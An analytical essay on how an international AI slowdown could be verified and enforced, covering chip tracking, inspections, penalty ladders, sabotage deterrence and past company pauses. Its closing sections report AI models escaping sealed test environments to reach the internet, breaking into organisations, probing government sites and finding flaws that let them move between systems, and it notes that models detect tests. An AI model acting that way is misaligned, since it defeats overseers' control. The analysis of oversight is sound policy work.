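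Using several methods together shortens the search. Suppose satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a hidden site in any month. Any one of them alone would take five months on average, but all three together would take about two. Real methods are less independent, since a government that is good at hiding sites from one is probably good at hiding them from the others.

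The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues combines these methods. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips using mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers, and the parties would move the chips into monitored facilities. If tracking new chips worked, the search for hidden ones would mostly take place at the start of the agreement. The parties would trust each other least then, but by Gan's calculation they would also have the most time to respond.

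### Knowing what the chips are doing

A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start by telling these two uses apart, but this is harder than counting chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that its author knew of no prototype that could verify which use was under way well enough to slow training substantially.

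*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the agreement must cover without exposing it. Governments willing to exempt some of that work, or to give up some secrecy, could presumably start earlier.

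The Oxford report compares devices built into AI chips with devices elsewhere in a data centre, such as in its network equipment. New functions inside chips would take years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design and make the new chips, which would then have to replace much of the existing stock. A rival would also struggle to confirm that a chip had no hidden functions, since nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices could use older, simpler technology that both sides could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months, although the cost and difficulty of using them everywhere are unknown.

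If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the treaty requires that the chips be switched off and checked to make sure they stay off. This is reliable and needs little new technology, but the owner loses all the income the chips would have earned. A country with many older chips that are hard to monitor would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the rule, or to leave some chips out of its declaration.

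### Why a limit on computing power can miss progress

A cap on operations limits the computation used to train a model but does not directly control the model's capability. Suppose better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year (an invented rate). After two years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that needed 4 × 10²⁴ operations when the parties signed, roughly the amount used for DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors who checked only chips and operations would report full compliance throughout.

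Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had worked out around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's treaty, knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail or help less in a large model, so researchers have to test them at scale, which takes far more chips. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still make a discovery, but would find it hard to use on the world's largest computers. This protection would weaken if algorithms became so efficient that a hidden cluster was enough by itself.

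People are another source of evidence. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Of the 28 measures in the paper, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, and both could begin without new technology. An American programme for reporting financial crime has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, which suggests that large rewards can attract them. But a secret AI project might have only a few carefully chosen employees who could report it, and even fewer if AI systems came to do most of the research.

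A more direct check is to test the models. If a party's models improve more than its permitted computing power and known methods can explain, it has probably made progress somewhere else. Scher treats such a result as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because nobody can predict a model's capabilities precisely and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Testing is also limited to trained models that the party hands over. It is therefore better at detecting gradual algorithmic progress by a mostly cooperative party than at giving early warning of a breakout.

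### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that monitoring can start before any of this technology is ready. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. AI companies already keep detailed records of their experiments, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them.

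With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips. They could check which experiments used the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and see which skills a company was teaching its models. According to AI Frontiers, they could make an unauthorised training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible at a company that has let them in, because a large run needs many chips, a lot of code and many people. Inspectors would find it harder to decide whether permitted safety research was also making models more capable, which is partly a matter of judgement.

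Inspectors at known companies would not find a secret government laboratory. AI Frontiers proposes looking for one by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that known projects declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. The figures in *How to Catch a GPU* suggest that this would work well for new chips but leave considerable doubt about those already sold.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a milder version of the same idea, since they would check only whether a company follows its own safety practices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do, could shorten or remove the lag in their model by revealing a company's progress before it deploys anything.

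But the lag ends only when the rival learns of the violation. An evaluator who finds a violation on the first day but has to keep it confidential does not shorten the lag. Evaluators at a participating company would therefore need the right to tell the other parties at least that a breach had occurred, even if they couldn't reveal what the company had built. The other parties would also have to believe them. Anthropic's American competitors might trust an evaluator Anthropic had let in, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't.

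| Scheme | What it could establish | Who would see the secrets | When it could start | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking in the MIRI treaty | Where chips are and where new ones go | Few people, since it needs little inside access | Soon for new chips, later for old ones | Better algorithms |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company keeps its own commitments | Evaluators the company admits | Has begun at Anthropic | Rivals may not hear the findings or believe them |
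| Whole-lab inspection | What a company's staff and computers are doing | Inspectors from the rival country | As soon as governments agree | Secret projects elsewhere |
| The Oxford report's verified data centres | Whether declared computations follow the rules | Ideally nobody | After several years of work | Undeclared computers |

Harack and colleagues agree with AI Frontiers that governments could set up human inspections fairly quickly, but think inspections are too unreliable and pose too great a security risk to support an agreement on their own. Much of the disagreement is about what governments would tolerate. AI Frontiers assumes that a frightened government would open its companies to a rival, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that would still work if it refused.

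### Why a compliant country might refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows why a country might refuse inspections even if it is complying with an agreement. Inspections that reveal enough to prove its compliance may also reveal how to attack it, or how weak it is.

In their model, one country might arm in secret while another monitors it. Let *s* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *R* is the most that the monitoring country could offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be after success than after punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. Leaving out discounting, the agreement can deter cheating if

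(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*))*R* ≥ *sG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the other country learns of the effort, either because it succeeds or because monitoring exposes it, multiplied by the reward the cheat would lose. The right side is the expected gain from trying, minus the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 20%, *R* is 3, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. Monitoring then has to expose an unfinished effort at least 50% of the time. If the effort is half as likely to succeed in each period, 19% is enough. Slowing a potential breakout therefore allows less intrusive inspections.

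Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring country would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. If the monitored country could safely allow inspections that would expose cheating 70% of the time, any level between 50% and 70% would suit both countries. If it could safely allow only 40%, no agreement would be possible, even if it did not intend to cheat.

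Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's behaviour before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. As a result, the inspections never convinced other governments that the programmes were over. Coe and Vaynman also find that most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

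How badly the two requirements conflict depends on what inspectors need to see and what else is nearby. AI research is a very difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. It takes little space, moves quickly and resembles ordinary software work, so inspectors would have to look closely, and the work they inspected would often itself be secret. Large data centres are easier to monitor because they are visible from outside. A first agreement between the United States and China is therefore more likely to limit chips and data centres than research, although that would leave algorithmic progress largely unchecked.

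China might find inspections more dangerous than the United States would. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, where inspectors could discover other things the government wants to hide, than for a state where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. But American companies have more advanced methods to protect, so the United States could be just as reluctant to accept inspections.

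AI Frontiers replies that inspections would give away little more, because the companies' secrets are already poorly protected. Staff change jobs, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs in company chat, and spies could obtain much of the rest. This is a fair answer to worries about commercial secrets, but not to the military problem. AI Frontiers itself suggests that a country could sabotage its rival's training runs if inspections broke down, and inspectors who had spent a year inside the rival's data centres would have learned a great deal about how to do that.

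Inspections could also reduce the time available for a response. In Gan's model, a follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader. Doubling the rate of copying would cut the catch-up time by about a third, by the simplified formula given earlier. If inspectors took the leader's methods back to a follower, they would have to discover violations sooner to give the same protection.

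### Proving compliance without showing the secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, some imperfect level of it is always enough to support an agreement, however tempting cheating is. Monitoring that showed only whether a country was complying would therefore solve the problem they describe. The Oxford report describes a way to come close to this with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal what the file contains, but the file's owner can use it later to prove that the file hasn't changed.

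Suppose China wants to show that a training run followed the rules. During the run, the Chinese data centre produces commitments to the code and data it uses and sends them to the United States. China later loads the code and data into a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected, and from which neither can extract the other's files. The neutral centre confirms that the files match the commitments and runs the agreed tests. It releases only the results, so the United States learns that the run followed the rules without seeing China's code or data.

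The commitments could come from confidential computing functions, which some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices that record all traffic on a data centre's network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the system. The chip functions would be quicker to introduce, but researchers do not yet know whether those functions can withstand attacks by a determined state. Nobody has yet worked out a realistic plan for a neutral data centre that both governments would trust with their most sensitive files.

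Automated code review could protect secrets in a similar way. Scher describes an AI system that would read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only about possible violations. Companies already use such tools to find bugs and security flaws. To use one to verify an agreement, inspectors would need to know that it had read all the code and that neither the company nor the AI was deceiving them. All of these methods apply only to computers that inspectors know about, so governments would still need to search for hidden ones.

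Governments could make inspections less threatening without waiting for new technology. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors are less likely to see it by accident. A country can do this alone, and it is much cheaper before a data centre is built than afterwards.

If the equipment takes five years to develop, a pause of a few years, like the one in Gan's simulation, will end before it is ready, and human inspectors will have to do most of the monitoring while the response window shrinks. Starting the work before an agreement would help. Two rivals could build and test a neutral data centre together without limiting their own AI development, and would have it ready if they later decided to slow down.

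## What should follow a suspected violation?

Inspectors will sometimes report violations that never happened. Suppose 5% of parties cheat in a given year, and inspections flag 90% of those that cheat and 10% of those that comply. Out of 1,000 parties, inspections would flag 45 of the 50 that cheat and 95 of the 950 that comply. A flagged party therefore has only a 32% chance of having cheated (45 out of 140). If a second, independent inspection also flags it, the chance rises to 81%.

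If every alarm ended the agreement, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years with one party under inspection, even if that party always complied. With two compliant parties inspected separately, the chance would be 35%. Waiting for two alarms would raise that to 90% and still catch 81% of cheats, but only if the same mistake can't affect both inspections. If the first alarm came from heavy electricity use at a factory, checking the same electricity records again would not independently confirm it.

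A government that has complied may also be unable to prove it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the example of China, where Beijing may not know where all the country's chips are because smugglers brought many of them in. It could fail to account for them even if it had no secret project, and Washington would probably not believe its explanation.

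### Punishing without ending the agreement

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how a cartel can survive when evidence of cheating is uncertain. Its members see only the market price, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a member secretly selling too much. They agree to respond to any low price with a price war of fixed length and then go back to limiting their sales.

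The same approach can be applied to two countries in a slowdown. The yearly payoffs match those in the earlier example of a pause with a known end. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Each country weights each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's. An alarm sounds in 10% of years if both comply and in 90% if one cheats. The inspectors can't tell which country set it off, so after an alarm both race for an agreed time.

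| Response to an alarm | Each country's expected total if both comply | Expected loss from cheating for a year | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for one year | 28.3 | 1.3 | No |
| Race for two years | 27.1 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Race for five years | 24.6 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Race permanently | 20.5 | 7.6 | Yes |

Cheating for a year raises a country's payoff by 2, so a two-year race is enough to deter it. A permanent race also deters cheating, but two honest countries lose about a quarter of the payoff they could have had.

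If the threat of a two-year race deters all cheating, every alarm is false, and both countries know it. They still have to race for two years after an alarm, because if they ignored alarms, they would benefit from cheating.

For AI, even two years of racing could be too long, since the countries might build something in that time that they can't undo. Safer temporary punishments include suspending chip deliveries or access to shared computers. The penalty should still outweigh what a party gains by cheating, but a harsher one mostly hurts parties that set off false alarms.

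### What people do when they can't be sure

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle this kind of doubt. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the version. In most versions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but when they saw their partner's move, they couldn't tell whether the partner had intended it.

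When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time despite the errors. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate in the version with the largest benefit:

| Moves reversed | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after punishing the partner |
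|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were more patient when a defection might have been an accident. In the versions where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies let a first defection pass, and many of them returned to cooperation after a punishment. A player who never forgives does badly under these conditions because errors are common. With one move in eight reversed, two players who always mean to cooperate have only a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an error. The finding seems solid, since FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one attempt to replicate it, which succeeded.

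Patience can also be exploited. One common strategy, tit-for-two-tats, punishes only after two defections in a row, so a partner who defects every other round is never punished. Parties to a slowdown who forgave every isolated alarm could be exploited in the same way. They could reduce this risk by counting alarms over several years instead of resetting the count after each clean inspection.

A related experiment, *It's the Thought That Counts*, suggests that it is worth finding out what a party intended. Rand and Fudenberg kept the random errors but let players see what their partners had meant to do. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to their partner's intention. In a slowdown, the equivalent would be an investigation that could distinguish a decision to cheat from a clerical mistake or an AI agent acting without orders.

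In both experiments, a player who forgave wrongly lost only a few points. Neither included anything like a breakout, in which a government that waited for a third alarm might lose the whole contest.

### A ladder of responses

The more harm a response would do to an innocent party, the surer the parties should be of guilt before they respond. If a response would do harm *h* to an innocent party and prevent harm *v* by a guilty one, it is worth making when the chance of guilt is above *h*/(*h* + *v*). Stopping a suspicious training run for two weeks might do a harm of 1 and prevent a harm of 20, so it would be justified at a 5% chance of guilt. Ending the agreement might do a harm of 60 and prevent the same 20, so it would require a chance above 75%.

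This favours graduated penalties, which begin mildly and get heavier as evidence accumulates. With the error rates above and independent inspections:

| Alarms in a row | Chance of cheating | Compliant parties that get this far | Cheats that get this far | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32% | 10% | 90% | Stop the suspicious work and inspect again |
| Two | 81% | 1% | 81% | Suspend chip deliveries |
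| Three | 97% | 0.1% | 73% | Heavy sanctions or an end to the agreement |

The drawback is delay. If each step took two months, the full ladder would take six, which would be fast enough at the start of Gan's simulated pause but too slow by the end of the second year, when the response window is shorter than six months. As the pause went on, the parties would have to speed up the inspections or start further up the ladder.

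A challenge inspection could shorten the first step. It gives a party the right to demand prompt access to any site it suspects, including an undeclared one. The other party's reply is evidence even before inspectors arrive. Suppose 80% of cheating parties would refuse, as would 20% of compliant ones. After one alarm, a refusal would raise the chance of cheating from 32% to 65%, and consent would lower it to 11%. A refusal would be weaker evidence if compliant governments also had secrets to protect, as Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests they often do.

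Demanding an inspection over a suspected violation amounts to an accusation, so governments may hesitate to do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI agreement could make inspections routine by letting each party request a set number a year without stating a reason.

Lighter penalties for self-reported violations would also help, especially where inspectors are unlikely to find the violations themselves. If the full penalty is 10 and inspectors would find a violation 30% of the time, the expected penalty for staying silent is 3. A company that discovered its own agents had started a forbidden experiment would then report it only if the penalty for a self-reported violation was below 3.

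### Fines that keep parties out

Heavier penalties deter cheating, but they also make joining riskier for honest parties, since inspectors may wrongly accuse them. Suppose a company gains 6 by joining and complying instead of staying out, and would gain another 8 by cheating secretly. To deter cheating, the fine must be at least 8 divided by the difference between the alarm rates for cheating and compliant companies, because compliant companies may be fined too. The fine must also be below 6 divided by the false-alarm rate, or honest companies will stay out.

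| Cheats that inspectors catch | Compliant companies they wrongly flag | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine at which honest companies join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 60 |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 30% | 13.3 | 20 |
| 50% | 30% | 40 | 20 |

In the last row, no fine works, because any fine large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest companies from joining. Catching more cheats lowers the fine needed for deterrence without discouraging honest companies. Reducing false alarms also lowers that fine, and it raises the largest fine honest companies would accept.

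Membership is probably worth least at the beginning, when many rivals are still outside and free to race. If joining were worth only 3 instead of 6, the upper limits would halve, and no fine would work in the third row either. The founders might therefore start with modest fines and raise them as the agreement grew, or offer early members extra benefits, such as access to shared computers. Under a national law that applied to every company, a company could stay out only by moving abroad. Governments could still choose not to join, and for those that did, the penalty for violating the agreement would more likely be sanctions or a loss of chips than a fine.

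### When is a threat believable?

By the time a party has to carry out a threat, the violation has already happened, and punishing it may only cause further harm. In the earlier example, each country would lose 2 a year during two years of racing, so after an alarm both would gain by agreeing not to punish the suspected violation. A country that expects such an agreement has less reason to fear being punished for cheating. Gan's condition for a believable restart is that the control a country would recover must outweigh the added cost and danger. This condition covers a single decision about whether to carry out a threat.

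A threat to punish is more credible if the punisher gains from carrying it out. Suppose that after a violation the offender must hold back for a year while the injured country advances. The offender gets 0 that year and the injured country gets 5. The injured country is willing to impose this penalty, and the offender will accept it if refusing would mean a permanent race. Cheating makes the penalty 80 percentage points more likely, and the penalty lowers the cheater's payoff by 3 a year later, so the expected loss is about 2.2 after discounting, slightly more than the 2 gained by cheating. A mistaken punishment also does less damage than a race, because the two countries together get 5 that year instead of 6, while a race would give them only 2.

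An AI agreement could compensate the injured country with some of the offender's chips, or with part of the offender's share of a joint computing cluster. Permission to build more dangerous AI would make little sense as compensation. But a country that gains from every finding against its rival has a reason to make false accusations, so someone else would have to decide whether a violation took place.

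### The threat of sabotage

Sabotage is another way to punish without racing. Since 2025, strategists have debated a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by anything from quietly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects the other to strike back. Supporters think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

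In Gan's game, a country too frightened of AI to restart its own programme has no way to punish cheating. Sabotage would give it one, and the more it feared AI, the more willing it would be to act. The threat of sabotage doesn't require an agreement, though it could support one.

The most obvious danger is escalation. Bombing a data centre on a rival's territory is an act of war, and the rival could retaliate against much more than data centres. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the idea unrealistic and argues that the AI race gives states a growing incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. It recommends making AI systems harder to disable, much as cybersecurity does for other networks. Such defences would make a panicked first strike less tempting, but they would also protect a country that was cheating, so a slowdown that relied on sabotage would have to limit them.

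It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. No particular training run marks the start of a bid for dominance, and at the error rates above, a state that attacked after one alarm would hit a compliant rival about two times in three. A victim that mistakes covert sabotage for an ordinary technical fault won't be deterred from trying again, and one that recognises it as an attack may want revenge.

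Waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act. Suppose a sabotage campaign has a 30% chance of success each month. It would have an 88% chance of working if it began six months before the rival's project finished, but only a 51% chance if it began two months before. Even successful sabotage might only delay the project, since the developers could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

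Plan A would make sabotage part of the agreement by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side's centres are exposed to the other. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's designers, explains the choice of locations. The United States couldn't defend its centres in Mongolia against China, so if the deal collapsed it would destroy them before leaving to keep China from taking them. China would do the same in Canada. If the centres were further from the rival, the two sides would be more likely to fight over them, or one side might seize and defend its own. Both might also decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

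Each country would keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportions close to those before the deal, so that neither would be left with no chips. According to Forethought, the chips in the exposed centres would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. Withholding these messages could be a milder response than destruction, because the rival could start sending them again if the alarm turned out to be false.

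Forethought doubts that either side could act fast enough. If an intelligence explosion took a week, finding it after several days might be too late. By then, the defector could have copied its new model and algorithms to another site, disabled the mechanism that shuts down the chips, and sent troops to defend its data centres. More members would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up and had some of its centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy all of them alone, and each would have to trust the other to destroy the rest.

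Forethought worries most that the wronged country would choose not to act. Under Plan A, China might hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would expect to lose its own, just as fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. Those losses would be certain and immediate, and the defector would still be ahead. To stop the defector from quickly rebuilding, the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By then, these might make up most of the physical economy.

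Suppose a country's economy is worth 100, and carrying out the threat would leave it with 60. If the alternative is a race that ends either in catastrophe or with everything intact, the country should carry out the threat only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 40%. If it must also destroy factories and robots, leaving it with 20, the threshold rises to 80%. Falling behind in the race would lower both thresholds, but the government in office at the time would still have to be very frightened of AI.

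The threat is also less believable from China than from the United States. Forethought calculates that by 2040 China would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only about a tenth as much if both fell back on cold storage. An American government could expect the destruction to increase its advantage, so it might be tempted to find a violation where there was none.

As one possible remedy, Forethought mentions letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but nobody could stop a mistaken strike. Even if the chance of a false alarm were only 1% a year, the chance of destroying the data centres by accident within ten years would be almost 10%.

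*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can see it. Experts would have to judge whether a dangerous AI project was under way, and they might well disagree. A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

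### Who decides what an anomaly means?

Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy data centres but, according to the essay, says almost nothing about how they would settle disputes before resorting to destruction. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different results from those that power alone would produce. Governments might hesitate to expose much of their economies to a rival without knowing how the two sides would resolve disagreements.

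One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought even a loosely structured deal would be better than none. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at about 20%, less than half the risk that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years. Many such collapses could begin with an argument over evidence that both sides had seen, which is a good reason to take disputes seriously.

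The simplest arrangement is to let each government judge for itself, but then the accuser and the accused each decide in their own favour. A joint panel would be better if its members judged independently. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. But if the American and Chinese members always side with their own governments, the third member decides every case alone, and the panel is right only 80% of the time. The choice of that member would then matter more than anything else about the panel, and both governments would fight over it. According to the essay, neither is likely to give other countries a deciding vote.

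The governments might find a panel easier to accept if it ruled only on the facts. It could estimate how likely it was that an anomaly came from a violation, and a ladder of responses agreed in advance would determine what followed. Neither government would then have to let foreigners decide whether to impose sanctions, and neither could invent a harsher penalty in the middle of a crisis. The rules would also have to cover cases where the panel can't agree. Stopping the disputed work while the panel deliberates is the safer default, since a short delay does little harm to an innocent party, but a party could hold up a rival's permitted research by making repeated accusations. Charging the accuser for the delay when an accusation fails would discourage this.

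Some evidence would be hard to put before any panel. If a spy told Washington about a secret Chinese project, revealing the source to the panel could get the spy killed, but withholding it would make the accusation look invented. The panel could use such a tip as grounds for a challenge inspection and base its ruling only on what the inspectors found.

Kokotajlo hopes the two governments would rarely need formal rulings. He compares Plan A to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other still planned together constantly. Hundreds of people on each side would be in regular contact, so a technician could explain an odd reading before it reached a president. This would probably resolve most honest mistakes, but it would help less if a government were cheating deliberately, because its officials would have explanations ready.

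## How have earlier pauses and limits held up?

AI companies have paused work several times, but never under an agreement that bound a rival to pause too. These pauses show how long a company will hold back on its own and how much outsiders can find out about it, but not whether rivals would keep an agreement. Evidence on that has to come from arms control and business cartels, where rivals limited themselves together and some cheated.

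| Episode | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who could check | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Rapid progress, including GPT-4 | Nothing | – | Nobody | It never began |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the coming Astra model could be a dangerous hacker | Some training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it, until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI | New security and monitoring rules |
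| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic | Its own judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model that reached the internet without permission | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | Software repairs and a block on internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps its embedded evaluators | Due to end in January |

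### Promises that nobody had to keep

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to step in if the companies couldn't arrange one quickly. No laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so his company may have done roughly what the signatories wanted for a while. But a rival couldn't have told whether OpenAI was holding back or just wasn't ready. In May, Google said it was training its next model, Gemini.

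Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. The promise lasted 29 months, until a new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

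The change makes Anthropic easier to predict. A promise to stop whatever rivals do is believable only from a company that would rather stop than race, and Anthropic has now said it would not stop in a close race. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, describes Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals do as a pledge it would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, but nobody has yet tested the offer.

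### OpenAI stops twice

After July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed the halted work job by job to decide what could resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

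OpenAI reports that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the work if the most serious kind of alarm sounds and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. A ladder of responses would begin with the same cautious default. The default is much easier to follow inside one company, where staff don't have to wonder whether a rival invented the alarm.

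The pressure to restart came partly from outside. At the briefing announcing the pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 August the company restarted its largest run, saying in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new security requirements were in place. Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, is quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release did not depend on the paused run, which was for later versions of Astra. Still, the whole episode delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

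Despite the new requirements, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed environment on 20 September, a little over three weeks after the restart. It sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed a separate problem, its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

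OpenAI ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on 20 September, five days before it was announced. Outsiders therefore learned of the restart 22 days late, twice the length of the pause. OpenAI had no obligation to give notice and broke no agreement, but a competitor that had paused on the condition that OpenAI did the same would have spent those three weeks paused alone.

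It is hard to judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon. At the time of the pause, Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether the company would look for the root cause or apply a superficial fix and resume as fast as it could. Besides fixing the original error, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming, but no outside group has confirmed that the environments are now secure. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. They had not verified those repairs either.

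### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also stopped some work over the summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments.

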